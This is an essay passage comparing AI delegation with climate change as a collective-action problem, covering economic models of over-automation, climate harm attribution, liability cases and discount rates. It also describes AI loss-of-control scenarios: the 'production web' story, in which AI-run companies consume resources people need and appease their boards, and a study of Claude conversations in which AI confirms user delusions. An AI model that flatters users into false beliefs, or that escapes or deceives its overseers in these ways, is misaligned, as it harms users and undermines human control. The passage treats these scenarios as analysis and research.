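Much of this depends on the value chosen for *h*. If delegation did no shared harm, the firms would choose 13 units instead of the 10 that would be best for them, and each would still earn 45.5 instead of 50. Competition alone would waste some effort but ruin no one. Critics of the comparison with climate change can therefore accept the whole argument about competition and still deny that delegation does much harm to third parties, or that the harm adds up as carbon dioxide emissions do.

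The model leaves out customers. Firms usually get ahead by charging less or offering something better, and customers keep that benefit even when the firms' gains against each other cancel out. Counting it would raise the joint optimum and might remove the part of the excess that comes from rivalry. The model also assumes that firms judge the value of delegation correctly and choose only once. In practice, a firm that finds AI less useful than expected can cut back, as Klarna did.

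*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) has the closest published model, in which the shared harm is lost sales. Each firm in a sector chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of AI. But laid-off workers spend less, including at firms in that sector. If the sector has *N* firms, the one that made the layoffs bears only 1/*N* of the sector's lost sales.

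In their illustrative example, AI does a task for 30 per cent of the wage, so a firm saves 70 per cent by automating it. Laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the sector's products, so each layoff costs the sector 35 per cent of a wage in sales. When there are very many firms, each ignores almost all of that loss and automates as if the gain were 70 per cent of a wage. Firms choosing together would subtract the loss and count a gain of only 35 per cent, so separate firms automate twice as much as they jointly should. A monopolist would automate the right amount, because all the lost sales would be its own. When firms decide separately, both workers and owners end up poorer than they would under joint restraint.

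Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also have a counterpart to *r*. When AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm can take market share by automating ahead of its rivals. But all the firms try this, so their gains in market share cancel out. This widens the gap between what firms choose separately and what they would choose jointly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution, however, that customers get more for their money and that better AI need not reduce overall welfare.

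In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, whether firms automate too much or too little depends on what happens to the people they lay off. If most of them moved into better-paid work, automation would raise the sector's sales, and firms would automate too little because each would get only a fraction of the benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this less likely, since displaced workers in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The model supports the claim that foresight does not stop competing firms from automating too much. It has little bearing on gradual disempowerment itself, because it concerns lost income, and people could keep their incomes through transfers while losing their influence over institutions.

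In both the climate and the delegation model, a charge equal to the harm done to others would bring separate choices into line with what is best for the group. For the ten firms it would be 7.5 per unit, of which 4.5 covers the harm to the other nine and 3 cancels the reward for getting ahead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies, including a universal basic income and a tax on profits, and find that only a tax on each automated task fully aligns the firms' choices with the joint optimum. Such a charge is easier to impose on firms than on countries, because a state can tax ten firms inside its borders but no government has that authority over ten states. This advantage shrinks if the firms compete across borders and each state worries that its own firms will lose.

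### When rivals' choices change the incentive

In the climate model, a country has the same reason to emit whatever the others do. In reality, it may have slightly less reason when others emit more. In his lecture, Nordhaus describes climate damage as growing faster than the temperature. If so, each extra tonne of coal a country burns does it more damage when other countries burn more. Their demand also raises the price of coal. A country rarely gains more from emitting because others emit, except in heavily traded goods such as steel, where a producer that pays for its emissions can lose orders to one that does not.

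Delegating may well pay more because others delegate. The simple version of the delegation model doesn't quite capture this. Rivalry raises what every firm delegates, but the reward for one more unit is always *r*, so a firm picks 12.5 units even if all its rivals abstain. Firms do respond to each other if each further step ahead of the rivals brings less than the last and each further step behind does more harm. For example, a firm slightly behind might lose a few customers, while one far behind loses its business. We can model this by subtracting from the payoff a quarter of the squared gap between the firm and its rivals. A firm then still chooses 12.5 units if its rivals delegate 12.5, but only 10 if they delegate 5.

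So delegation can spread from firm to firm in a way that emissions mostly do not, and a firm that holds back alone may be driven out of business. A country that cuts its emissions bears the expense but survives. The same feature also helps restraint spread. In the modified model, a firm whose rivals cut back wants to cut back too, though by less, while a country in the original climate model gains nothing by joining in. An agreement on delegation might therefore need less enforcement than the simple version suggests, provided enough firms join at the start.

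### Whether firms delegate because their rivals do

All of this depends on *r* being substantial in practice, and the evidence for that is weak. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas collect news reports of companies that replaced staff with AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Salesforce, a business software company, replaced 4,000 customer support workers. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in over half the cases.

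These reports show that some firms are delegating quickly, but not why. Dorsey said AI had made the roles unnecessary. In the model, that is a large *a*, and it would apply equally to a firm with no competitors. His prediction about other companies comes closer to a claim about rivalry, but it is still a prediction. Executives also have a reason to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it makes a shrinking company look modern. Better evidence would compare firms whose direct competitors had adopted AI with similar firms whose competitors had not.

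Firms also automate for reasons other than keeping up with competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that companies under scrutiny for how they treat workers invested specifically in AI automation, rather than in information technology generally.

Some evidence points the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to administrative records of their pay and hours. Most employers encouraged their staff to use AI chatbots, but users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, and neither pay nor hours changed measurably. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover chatbots that help with a task, not newer systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Still, they show that firms can adopt AI widely and get little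 from it for a while. Klarna's retreat also points this way, since competition did not force it to keep an arrangement that made its service worse.

For now, firms have some freedom to delegate slowly or change their minds, perhaps because rivalry is weak or because AI is not yet good enough for a firm's lead in using it to matter. In the second case, *r* would grow as AI improves, as *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes in its scenario of firms that need more AI just to keep pace.

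### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a fictional story that follows that assumption to its conclusion. The story falls under "diffusion of responsibility", the category for harms that no single creator or user is mainly accountable for. A real but much smaller example in this category is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. People were able to intervene and reverse the damage.

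The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that managers automate most of their own jobs, and later versions take over engineering and then nearly everything else. Life improves for a while, as goods become cheaper and many people who lose their jobs leave with enough money to retire. Some companies keep human workers, but they cannot match the prices of automated competitors and fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then start to trade mostly with one another. Critch and Russell call the result a "production web", a group of companies that can supply all of each other's needs without human involvement. This web eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

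They trace this to two competitive pressures. Companies automate internally because it makes them faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster. The second pressure could also spread delegation. A company that still needs a person to approve each contract loses little while its suppliers and customers need one too, but loses a lot once they don't.

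In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms that lay off too many people lose sales and would all gain from stopping, so their owners have a reason to support a tax or a binding rule. The production web also removes this restraint, because companies that sell to each other don't need human customers. As a group, they would gain nothing from holding back, and only people would have a reason to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about institutions in general.

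This is a story, so it is evidence only that the steps fit together. Nobody has shown that a closed loop of companies could run without people, or that states would let one control land and water. The story is also an imperfect example of people losing collective control while keeping individual control. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that their software learned by imitating human managers, so at first they do roughly what their owners want. Later, board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, so by then they have lost individual control as well.

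Critch and Russell compare the web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. They attribute this to oil companies interfering with regulators, a cause absent from the ten-country model, and they expect an AI industry could do the same much faster. Lobbying plays hardly any part in the story, though. Regulators try to audit the companies but find no paper trail that a person can follow. The web turns from helpful to harmful so gradually that nobody can organise against it until people already depend on it for their basic needs.

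## Harms spread too thin to trace

A 25-mile drive in a large petrol car releases about 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The gas mixes through the atmosphere, so eight billion people, and many more not yet born, share whatever harm it does. None of them could trace their share back to the driver.

In the model of ten countries, each government emits too much because it counts only its own losses. When each contribution is tiny, even a driver who cares about everyone may conclude that staying at home would help nobody. Tiny contributions also weaken accountability. A court normally asks whether the damage would have happened without the defendant, and someone whose house floods can't show that any particular driver made the difference.

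### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He surveys the moral principles that might forbid it and finds none he can defend. He argues that global warming would happen without the drive, and that the drive would not cause it alone. Greenhouse gases are harmless in small quantities, he says, and there is no reason to single out this drive from all other emissions as the cause. He allows that staying at home may be morally better. He also thinks governments have a duty to act, and that a worried driver would do better to campaign for new laws than to give up driving. If he is right, individual conscience can't be relied on to limit emissions, so limiting them depends almost entirely on collective control.

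The puzzle is not limited to climate change. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes thousands of factories that release a toxin through tall chimneys. The wind scatters it so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. A single molecule makes no difference to anyone's health, but people breathe in thousands and fall ill. Each owner can apparently say truthfully that their own factory harms nobody. This is awkward for consequentialists, who judge an act by the difference it makes to outcomes, because the outcome is bad but no single factory seems to have made a difference to it.

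Kagan rejects as bookkeeping the idea that each of *n* polluters is responsible for 1/*n* of the harm, since a share of the total does not show what would have changed if one owner's factory had been cleaner. His own answer relies on probability. Suppose a shop orders another crate of *N* chickens each time it sells *N*. Most purchases change nothing, but one in *N* triggers an order for *N* more. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/*N* × *N*, or one dead chicken, as the blog post *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) puts it. Kagan thinks the factories work in the same way, because if enough molecules make a person ill, at some point one more must make a difference.

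*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) disputes this reply. Real supply chains have slack, because shops throw away unsold meat and wholesalers smooth out their orders. One customer's chance of triggering a change may therefore be far below 1/*N*, and the expected effect far below one chicken. Nefsky, another philosopher, points out that one can also accept that an act makes no difference and look for another reason against it. She doubts that Kagan's approach works where a bad outcome has no sharp boundary. If there is no exact point at which a hazy sky becomes gloomy, it is hard to see how one particle could make it gloomy.

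*Against Denialism* (Broome, 2019) applies the argument from expected harm to climate change. Weather is chaotic, so driving a car today will change which typhoons form decades from now and whom they strike. Some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and others will be spared, but nobody can know who. On average, though, extra carbon dioxide does more harm than good, and the social cost of carbon is an estimate of how much. The drive therefore does expected harm, even if by luck it turns out to do none.

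In *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, Bakshi (2023) objects that this reasoning would also condemn breathing, because every breath releases carbon dioxide and disturbs the weather. He adds that staying at home disturbs the weather too, so Broome's argument would make it as wrong as driving.

Neither objection seems strong. The carbon in our breath came from the air recently, by way of food, so breathing adds almost no net carbon dioxide. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this reply because Broome considers only expected harm, but expected harm depends on an act's net emissions. We have no reason to expect the random weather effects of staying at home to be better or worse than those of driving. Unlike staying at home, though, driving also pushes the climate slightly towards warming. Although the typhoons show that a small cause can have large effects, the expected harm of driving comes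 from that push.

### How much harm a tonne does

In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated that an average American's emissions will cause one or two people to suffer seriously or die. He took that American's share of the relevant emissions to be about one part in two billion and assumed that climate change would seriously harm four billion people over the next thousand years, which gives two people. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, objects that this type of calculation does not estimate expected harm, because it ignores the probability that one person's emissions will have any effect. The calculation resembles the 1/*n* shares that Kagan rejects.

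Daniel Bressler's "mortality cost of carbon", published in *Nature Communications* in 2021, avoids that problem by modelling what happens when the world emits slightly more. In the central estimate, an extra 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, roughly the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans, causes one additional death by 2100. Bressler counted only deaths from changes in temperature, not from floods, crop failures or war, but he also assumed about 4 °C of warming by 2100, which is more than forecasters now expect. The uncertainty range runs from a small net saving of lives to three times as many deaths as the central estimate.

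| Estimate | Emissions | Harm | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolt, 2011 | One American lifetime | One or two people suffer seriously or die | Four billion victims over 1,000 years; equal shares per tonne |
| Bressler, 2021 | 4,434 tonnes | One death by 2100 | Temperature deaths only; about 4 °C by 2100 |
| Broome, 2021 | An average American's emissions | Six or seven years of life | Very weak climate policy |
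| Broome, 2021 | An average American's emissions | About half a year of life | Moderately strong climate policy |
| *The focus on emissions* | One tonne | About 4 hours of life | A "plausible scenario" for climate change |

The figures in years come from Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*. They show that the harm one person does varies by a factor of about 13, depending on what everybody else does. *The focus on emissions*, an essay on utilitarianism and climate change, reaches its figure of 4 hours by working backwards from a published study that gave only the monetary value of the lives lost, and calls the result very rough. It is still close to Broome's lower estimate of half a year of lost life, which comes to 3.5 hours a tonne at Bressler's rate of about 1,270 tonnes per American lifetime.

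At 4 hours of life lost per tonne, the 14 kilograms emitted on the Sunday drive shorten people's lives by a total of about three and a half minutes, or 25 billionths of a second for each person alive. Sinnott-Armstrong's driver is probably wrong to think the drive does no expected harm. But the harm is far too small for any victim to notice, and almost none of it falls on the driver.

Even people who accept these numbers may not feel obliged to emit less. *The focus on emissions* calculates that $10 spent preventing a tonne of emissions saves about 4 hours of life, while giving it to a good malaria charity saves more than 500. A utilitarian with limited money should therefore give to the charity. According to the essay, governments should do more to cut emissions because they control far greater resources.

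### Why every tonne counts alike

Such estimates are possible because warming is close to proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Each additional tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs much of the radiation it can. This is roughly offset because oceans and forests take up a smaller fraction of each new tonne as the total grows, so more of it stays in the air. The date of an emission also makes little difference to the eventual warming, and the place makes almost none, because the gas mixes around the globe.

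The IPCC's coefficient of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes has a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. If *E* is the amount emitted in billions of tonnes, then

warming = 0.45 °C × *E*/1,000.

A large coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year for 40 years emits 160 million tonnes in total, or 0.16 billion, which warms the world by 0.45 × 0.16/1,000 = 0.00007 °C. The likely range is 0.00004 to 0.0001 °C. By the same formula, the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026 will add about 0.02 °C.

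The proportionality between emissions and warming helps to answer several of the philosophers' doubts. Budolfson's objection has less force here than it has for chickens, because the atmosphere has no buffer like the butcher's unsold stock, and even the first emissions cause warming. One more tonne also causes about as much warming as the average tonne, so the shares that Kagan dismissed as bookkeeping are roughly right for temperature. This makes Nolt's method more defensible than Gesang suggests.

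The regularity applies only to warming caused by carbon dioxide. Damage may grow faster than temperature. Methane and other gases have to be treated separately because they trap different amounts of heat and stay in the atmosphere for different lengths of time.

### From tonnes to defendants

Because tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, investigators can add them up by company. The Carbon Majors database, which the researcher Richard Heede created and the think tank InfluenceMap now runs, uses production records from coal, oil, gas and cement companies. Its 2024 edition traced 72 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels and cement since the Industrial Revolution to 122 producers, some of them states. The next edition linked 36 companies to more than half of the emissions in 2023.

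Most of that carbon dioxide came from customers who burned the fuel. The same tonne could be assigned to the company that pumped the oil, the airline that burned it or the passenger who bought a ticket. Physicists can calculate how much the tonne warms the planet, but that doesn't determine who should answer for it. One practical reason to count by producer is that a court can deal with 36 companies more easily than with a billion drivers.

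Callahan and Mankin published a paper on the scientific case for climate liability in *Nature* in April 2025. They simulated the climate with and without a given company's emissions, including those from the fuel it sold. They then estimated how much hotter these emissions had made the five hottest days of the year in each region, and used past economic data to convert the extra heat into lost income. Emissions linked to Chevron, the largest investor-owned emitter in their data, very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from 1991 to 2020.

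That range covers only losses from extreme heat. Without Chevron, other companies would probably have sold more oil, so its absence would have prevented less damage than the study attributes to it. But every producer could make that argument, and accepting it from all of them would leave nobody responsible.

Courts have become less willing to excuse an emitter because its share is small. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the Netherlands emits too little to matter, and upheld an order to cut emissions to 25 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. In Germany, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who lives below a swollen glacial lake, sued the power company RWE for 0.47 per cent of the cost of flood protection, its estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm held that large emitters can in principle be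 liable for such costs, even when the harm is far away. It dismissed his claim, however, because it found the risk of a flood reaching his house too low.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously held, in a non-binding advisory opinion, that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state can breach that duty by failing to act on fossil fuel production, licences or subsidies. Other states can hold it responsible even though many countries contributed to the damage, and the court noted that science can determine each state's share of global emissions. Compensation, however, requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and a particular loss, which judges must assess case by case.

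An emitter's contribution to global warming has become fairly easy to prove, but it is still hard to prove that warming caused a particular person's loss. By the end of 2025, no court had ordered a fossil fuel company to pay damages for its contribution to climate change. In 2024, Vermont and New York tried to avoid the need to prove individual losses by passing laws that bill large fossil fuel producers for the cost of adapting to climate change, in proportion to their past emissions. The US government sued to block both laws the following year.

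### What would count as a tonne of delegation

A tonne of carbon dioxide is a useful unit because people can measure it and it always warms the climate, with the same effect wherever it comes from. An equivalent unit for AI delegation would measure how much human influence each delegated decision removes.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer version of their conference paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose measures for each area where they expect people to lose influence.

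| Area | Proposed measures | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income, separate from those of labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Labour's share of income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; how well AI can persuade, move people emotionally or create ideologies | A book written with AI may still express its author's views |
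| State | The complexity of laws; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services; whether voting still affects outcomes | Laws were hard to read long before AI |

Kulveit and colleagues also want to watch for effects that cross from one area to another, such as AI systems lobbying. They acknowledge that measurement is difficult because there is often no outside reference point for how well an institution serves people. Some measures do have a baseline. Labour's share of US national income, for example, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be informative. But the rows of the table have no common unit, so there is no way to weigh AI-written songs against AI-drafted laws.

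A plain count of delegated tasks is easier to obtain, but in it a corrected spelling counts as much as a rejected asylum claim. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. The share fell back later that year.

### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

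*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct measurement so far, an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers are at Anthropic, and two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has not been disempowered in this sense.

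Transcripts rarely show what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. One example of severe "reality distortion" is an AI confirming a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. In cases of "action distortion", users asked for complete messages to send to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

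Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two forms were rarer. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so. At the measured rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 involving distorted beliefs.

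Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in conversations that users submitted as feedback. The increase may reflect a change in who sends feedback, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why it happened.

Most of the damage they describe falls on the user or people close to the user, whereas nearly all the harm from the Sunday drive falls on strangers. Their measure also misses what Kulveit and colleagues fear most, because a manager with accurate beliefs and firm values might score zero while replacing a whole department with AI.

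The results by subject show how much the two concepts differ. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations, but fewer than 1 per cent of those showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A measure based on human work would probably rank software development higher, since AI is quickly taking over paid programming work. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two concepts could be connected, because teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well, but they have not measured whether this happens.

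### Why the harms may not add up

Burning a tonne of coal warms the planet whatever the heat is used for, but delegating a decision to AI can either reduce a person's influence or increase it. A tenant who uses AI to understand a lease and challenge an unlawful eviction, for example, gains control over their life. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an unsolved research question.

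Asking users would not settle whether delegation harmed them. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. These users may have liked flattery that they would later regret, or they may have sincerely wanted somebody else to decide. An emitter's benefit, such as a warm house, can be distinguished from the harm done by the gas in the air. But when someone is glad not to have to decide, handing over the decision is both the benefit and the possible loss of influence.

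Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose ten people approve a company's spending by majority vote, and one by one they let AI systems vote for them. After four have delegated, the other six can still pass anything they agree on, but after a fifth delegates, the remaining five cannot. The first four delegations seem harmless and the fifth decisive, although the fifth would have changed little without the others. Someone who doesn't know how many colleagues have delegated could use Kagan's argument and count an expected share of the harm, but someone who knows that nobody else has could reasonably count almost none. Institutions have the kind of slack that Budolfson finds in supply chains, and nobody knows how much. Nefsky's worry also applies, because there may be no exact point at which people stop having meaningful influence.

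The harm from one party's delegation to AI also depends on what others delegate. If a company uses AI to write its letters to a regulator, or the regulator uses AI to read them, a person still takes part in the exchange, but if both do, no one does. If this causes a harm of 1 that would disappear if either side went back to using people, then measuring each side's responsibility by the harm it could have prevented makes each responsible for the whole harm, and the total is 2. By contrast, oil companies' contributions to warming can be added with little error because warming is nearly proportional to emissions.

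Some remedies improve one measure of human influence but worsen another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend more on the state, which would have less need of them.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates the two kinds of risk in a similar way. The paper classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and the environmental damage from AI's energy use as linear. It also describes gradual loss of control as mainly harming those involved in the activity, and environmental damage as spilling over to outsiders. The examples above support the first distinction well. The second is doubtful because Chin's own scenario includes workers who lose their jobs and cannot afford necessities, even though they may not have delegated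 anything.

If delegation has no common unit like the tonne for emissions, some of the tools now used for climate change will be hard to copy. It might be fairly easy to trace who delegated what, because computers can log each decision and a few firms supply most of the models, but it would be much harder to work out how much harm each delegation did. A tax on every automated task, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour as a remedy for lost sales, would apply to the tenant's legal advice and the regulator's automated reader alike.

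The climate record also suggests that a good unit takes time to find and is not enough by itself. Researchers did not establish that warming is proportional to total emissions until around 2009, 17 years after governments signed the Framework Convention, and emissions have risen since. Governments could also act without a unit by requiring people to make certain critical decisions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues propose such rules, but expect companies to look for ways around them when delegation is profitable. For example, an official could formally comply while approving whatever an AI system recommends.

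## Discounting and costs that arrive later

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be warming the planet in the 22nd century, when almost everyone who benefited from burning the fuel will be dead. To compare that damage with the cost of preventing it now, economists use a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which they reduce a future cost or benefit to get its value today. At 3 per cent, £103 a year from now is worth £100 today, as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains. The choice of rate hardly matters over one year, but over a century it can change the value today fiftyfold.

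### The Ramsey formula

The usual way to choose the rate is a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

Greaves defines the terms in *Discounting for climate change*. The growth rate of average consumption per person is *g*, and *η* (eta) is how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, someone who consumes 1 per cent more gets 1 per cent less benefit from an extra pound, and if *η* is 2, they get 2 per cent less. The product *ηg* discounts future losses because the people who suffer them will probably be richer than we are. The "rate of pure time preference", *δ* (delta), discounts well-being itself just because it comes later.

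The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern set *δ* at 0.1 per cent, solely to account for the chance that something other than climate change wipes out humanity first. William Nordhaus used higher values for all three terms in his 2007 model. The value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is $1 trillion divided by (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰.

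| | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

At Stern's rate it is worth paying up to $249 billion now to prevent the damage, about 53 times as much as at Nordhaus's rate. *δ* accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, though much of the argument was about it. Replacing only Stern's *δ* with Nordhaus's lowers the $249 billion to $63 billion, while replacing only his *η* and *g* lowers it to $18 billion. So the assumption that future people will be much richer, and will gain little from each extra dollar, matters more than impatience.

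### The case for each rate

The ethical case for a low rate starts from impartiality. Curing a headache does as much good in 2126 as in 2026, so the date alone is no reason to value it less. Greaves also argues from a case in which Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected, yet with a positive *δ* her living later can rank as the worse outcome.

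Defenders of a positive *δ* reply that morality lets people favour those close to them, and they worry that a zero rate would demand too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, it would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01 per cent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that, on Stern's assumptions, it would be worth giving up 15 per cent of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The example is a good reason to distrust a near-zero rate, although it also assumes that we could be certain of a tiny loss that begins two centuries from now and never ends.

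Nordhaus prefers to take the discount rate from markets, where he finds returns of around 6 per cent. If $4.7 billion earns 5.5 per cent a year, it grows to $1 trillion in a century. Spending more than $4.7 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage in a century would apparently leave future people worse off than investing the money for them. But somebody would have to make that investment, leave it alone for 100 years and pay the proceeds to the people harmed by climate change. Market returns also leave out externalities, so a coal plant's profits count towards the return on capital while its damage to the climate does not.

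Some economists also argue on democratic grounds that the discount rate should reflect the preferences people reveal when they save. Nordhaus accuses Stern of overriding those preferences and taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner." Greaves replies that savings show how people weigh their own future, not how they weigh the lives of others, and that future generations cannot take part in today's markets.

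Both sides' discount rates are open to question. The *ηg* term assumes that the people who benefit from emissions cuts will be richer than those who pay for them. But rich countries would pay most of the cost, and a poor farmer in 2100 may be no richer than a German taxpayer is now. In that case the term shrinks and could become negative.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubts Stern's low rate but thinks economists know much less about the right rate than they had thought. This uncertainty favours a low rate for the distant future. If 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are equally likely, the expected present value of the $1 trillion is the average of $249 billion and $4.7 billion, or about $127 billion. A single rate of 2.1 per cent gives about the same figure. Some governments already use lower rates for more distant effects. Greaves notes that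 British guidance from 2003 used 1 per cent for effects more than 200 years away.

### What the US government did with its estimate

The discount rate is one of the main inputs to the social cost of carbon. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its latest figures in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $120 at a rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 (the central figure) at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

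Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) gives the government's previous estimate as $51 at a 3 per cent discount rate. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* defends lowering the rate to 2 per cent partly because market interest rates had fallen since the government chose 3 per cent in 2003. Nordhaus had used market returns to argue for a high rate, but by 2023 market evidence supported a rate closer to Stern's. EPA also updated its science, so the lower rate explains only part of the increase. EPA (2024) acknowledges that its figures still omit many kinds of damage.

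Some researchers have since estimated much larger losses. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimated a social cost of $1,056 a tonne, mainly because they found that 1 °C of global warming lowers world output by 12 per cent. They inferred this from about sixty years of global temperatures, which is little data for such a large claim. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, projected that climate change would cut average incomes by 19 per cent within about 25 years. They retracted the paper in December 2025 after other economists showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results. At the other extreme, Agarwala and Tol put the social cost at about $2 a tonne. Researchers now disagree about damage at least as much as they disagree about discounting.

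The US government no longer uses any of these numbers as a common standard. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group that maintained them. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies not to convert emissions into dollars, even when court rulings require them to measure those emissions, arguing that the uncertainties are too great. The first of the eight uncertainties Clark lists is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, and the last is the discount rate. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the official estimate, told Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

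EPA had prepared its report for a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas production. According to Zycher (2026), in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, the administration announced in late October 2026 that it would rescind that rule. Leaving climate damage out of a cost-benefit comparison has the same effect as setting it at zero, whereas discounting always leaves it some value, even at 5.5 per cent over a century.

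### How much the delay slowed action

There is little evidence that formal discounting held back climate policy for most of the period since 1988. US agencies have used the social cost of carbon only since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Nordhaus writes that President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 with "no discernible economic analysis". Even now, discounting does not decide every rule. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026).

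Nordhaus used a high discount rate and still recommended a "climate-policy ramp" of modest cuts at first and much deeper ones later. He described the Stern Review as "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size". Yet carbon prices averaged no more than a tenth of the price he considered efficient. Discounting may have made a slow start look respectable, but governments did less than even the economists who discounted heavily advised.

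Politicians can be short-sighted without using a discount rate. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though it estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A leader who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to spend after a disaster rather than before it. The same incentive probably weakens climate policy, since voters notice a fuel tax immediately and may never notice the flood it helped to prevent. But the study covers only disasters, so it shows that the incentive exists, not that it affects climate policy.

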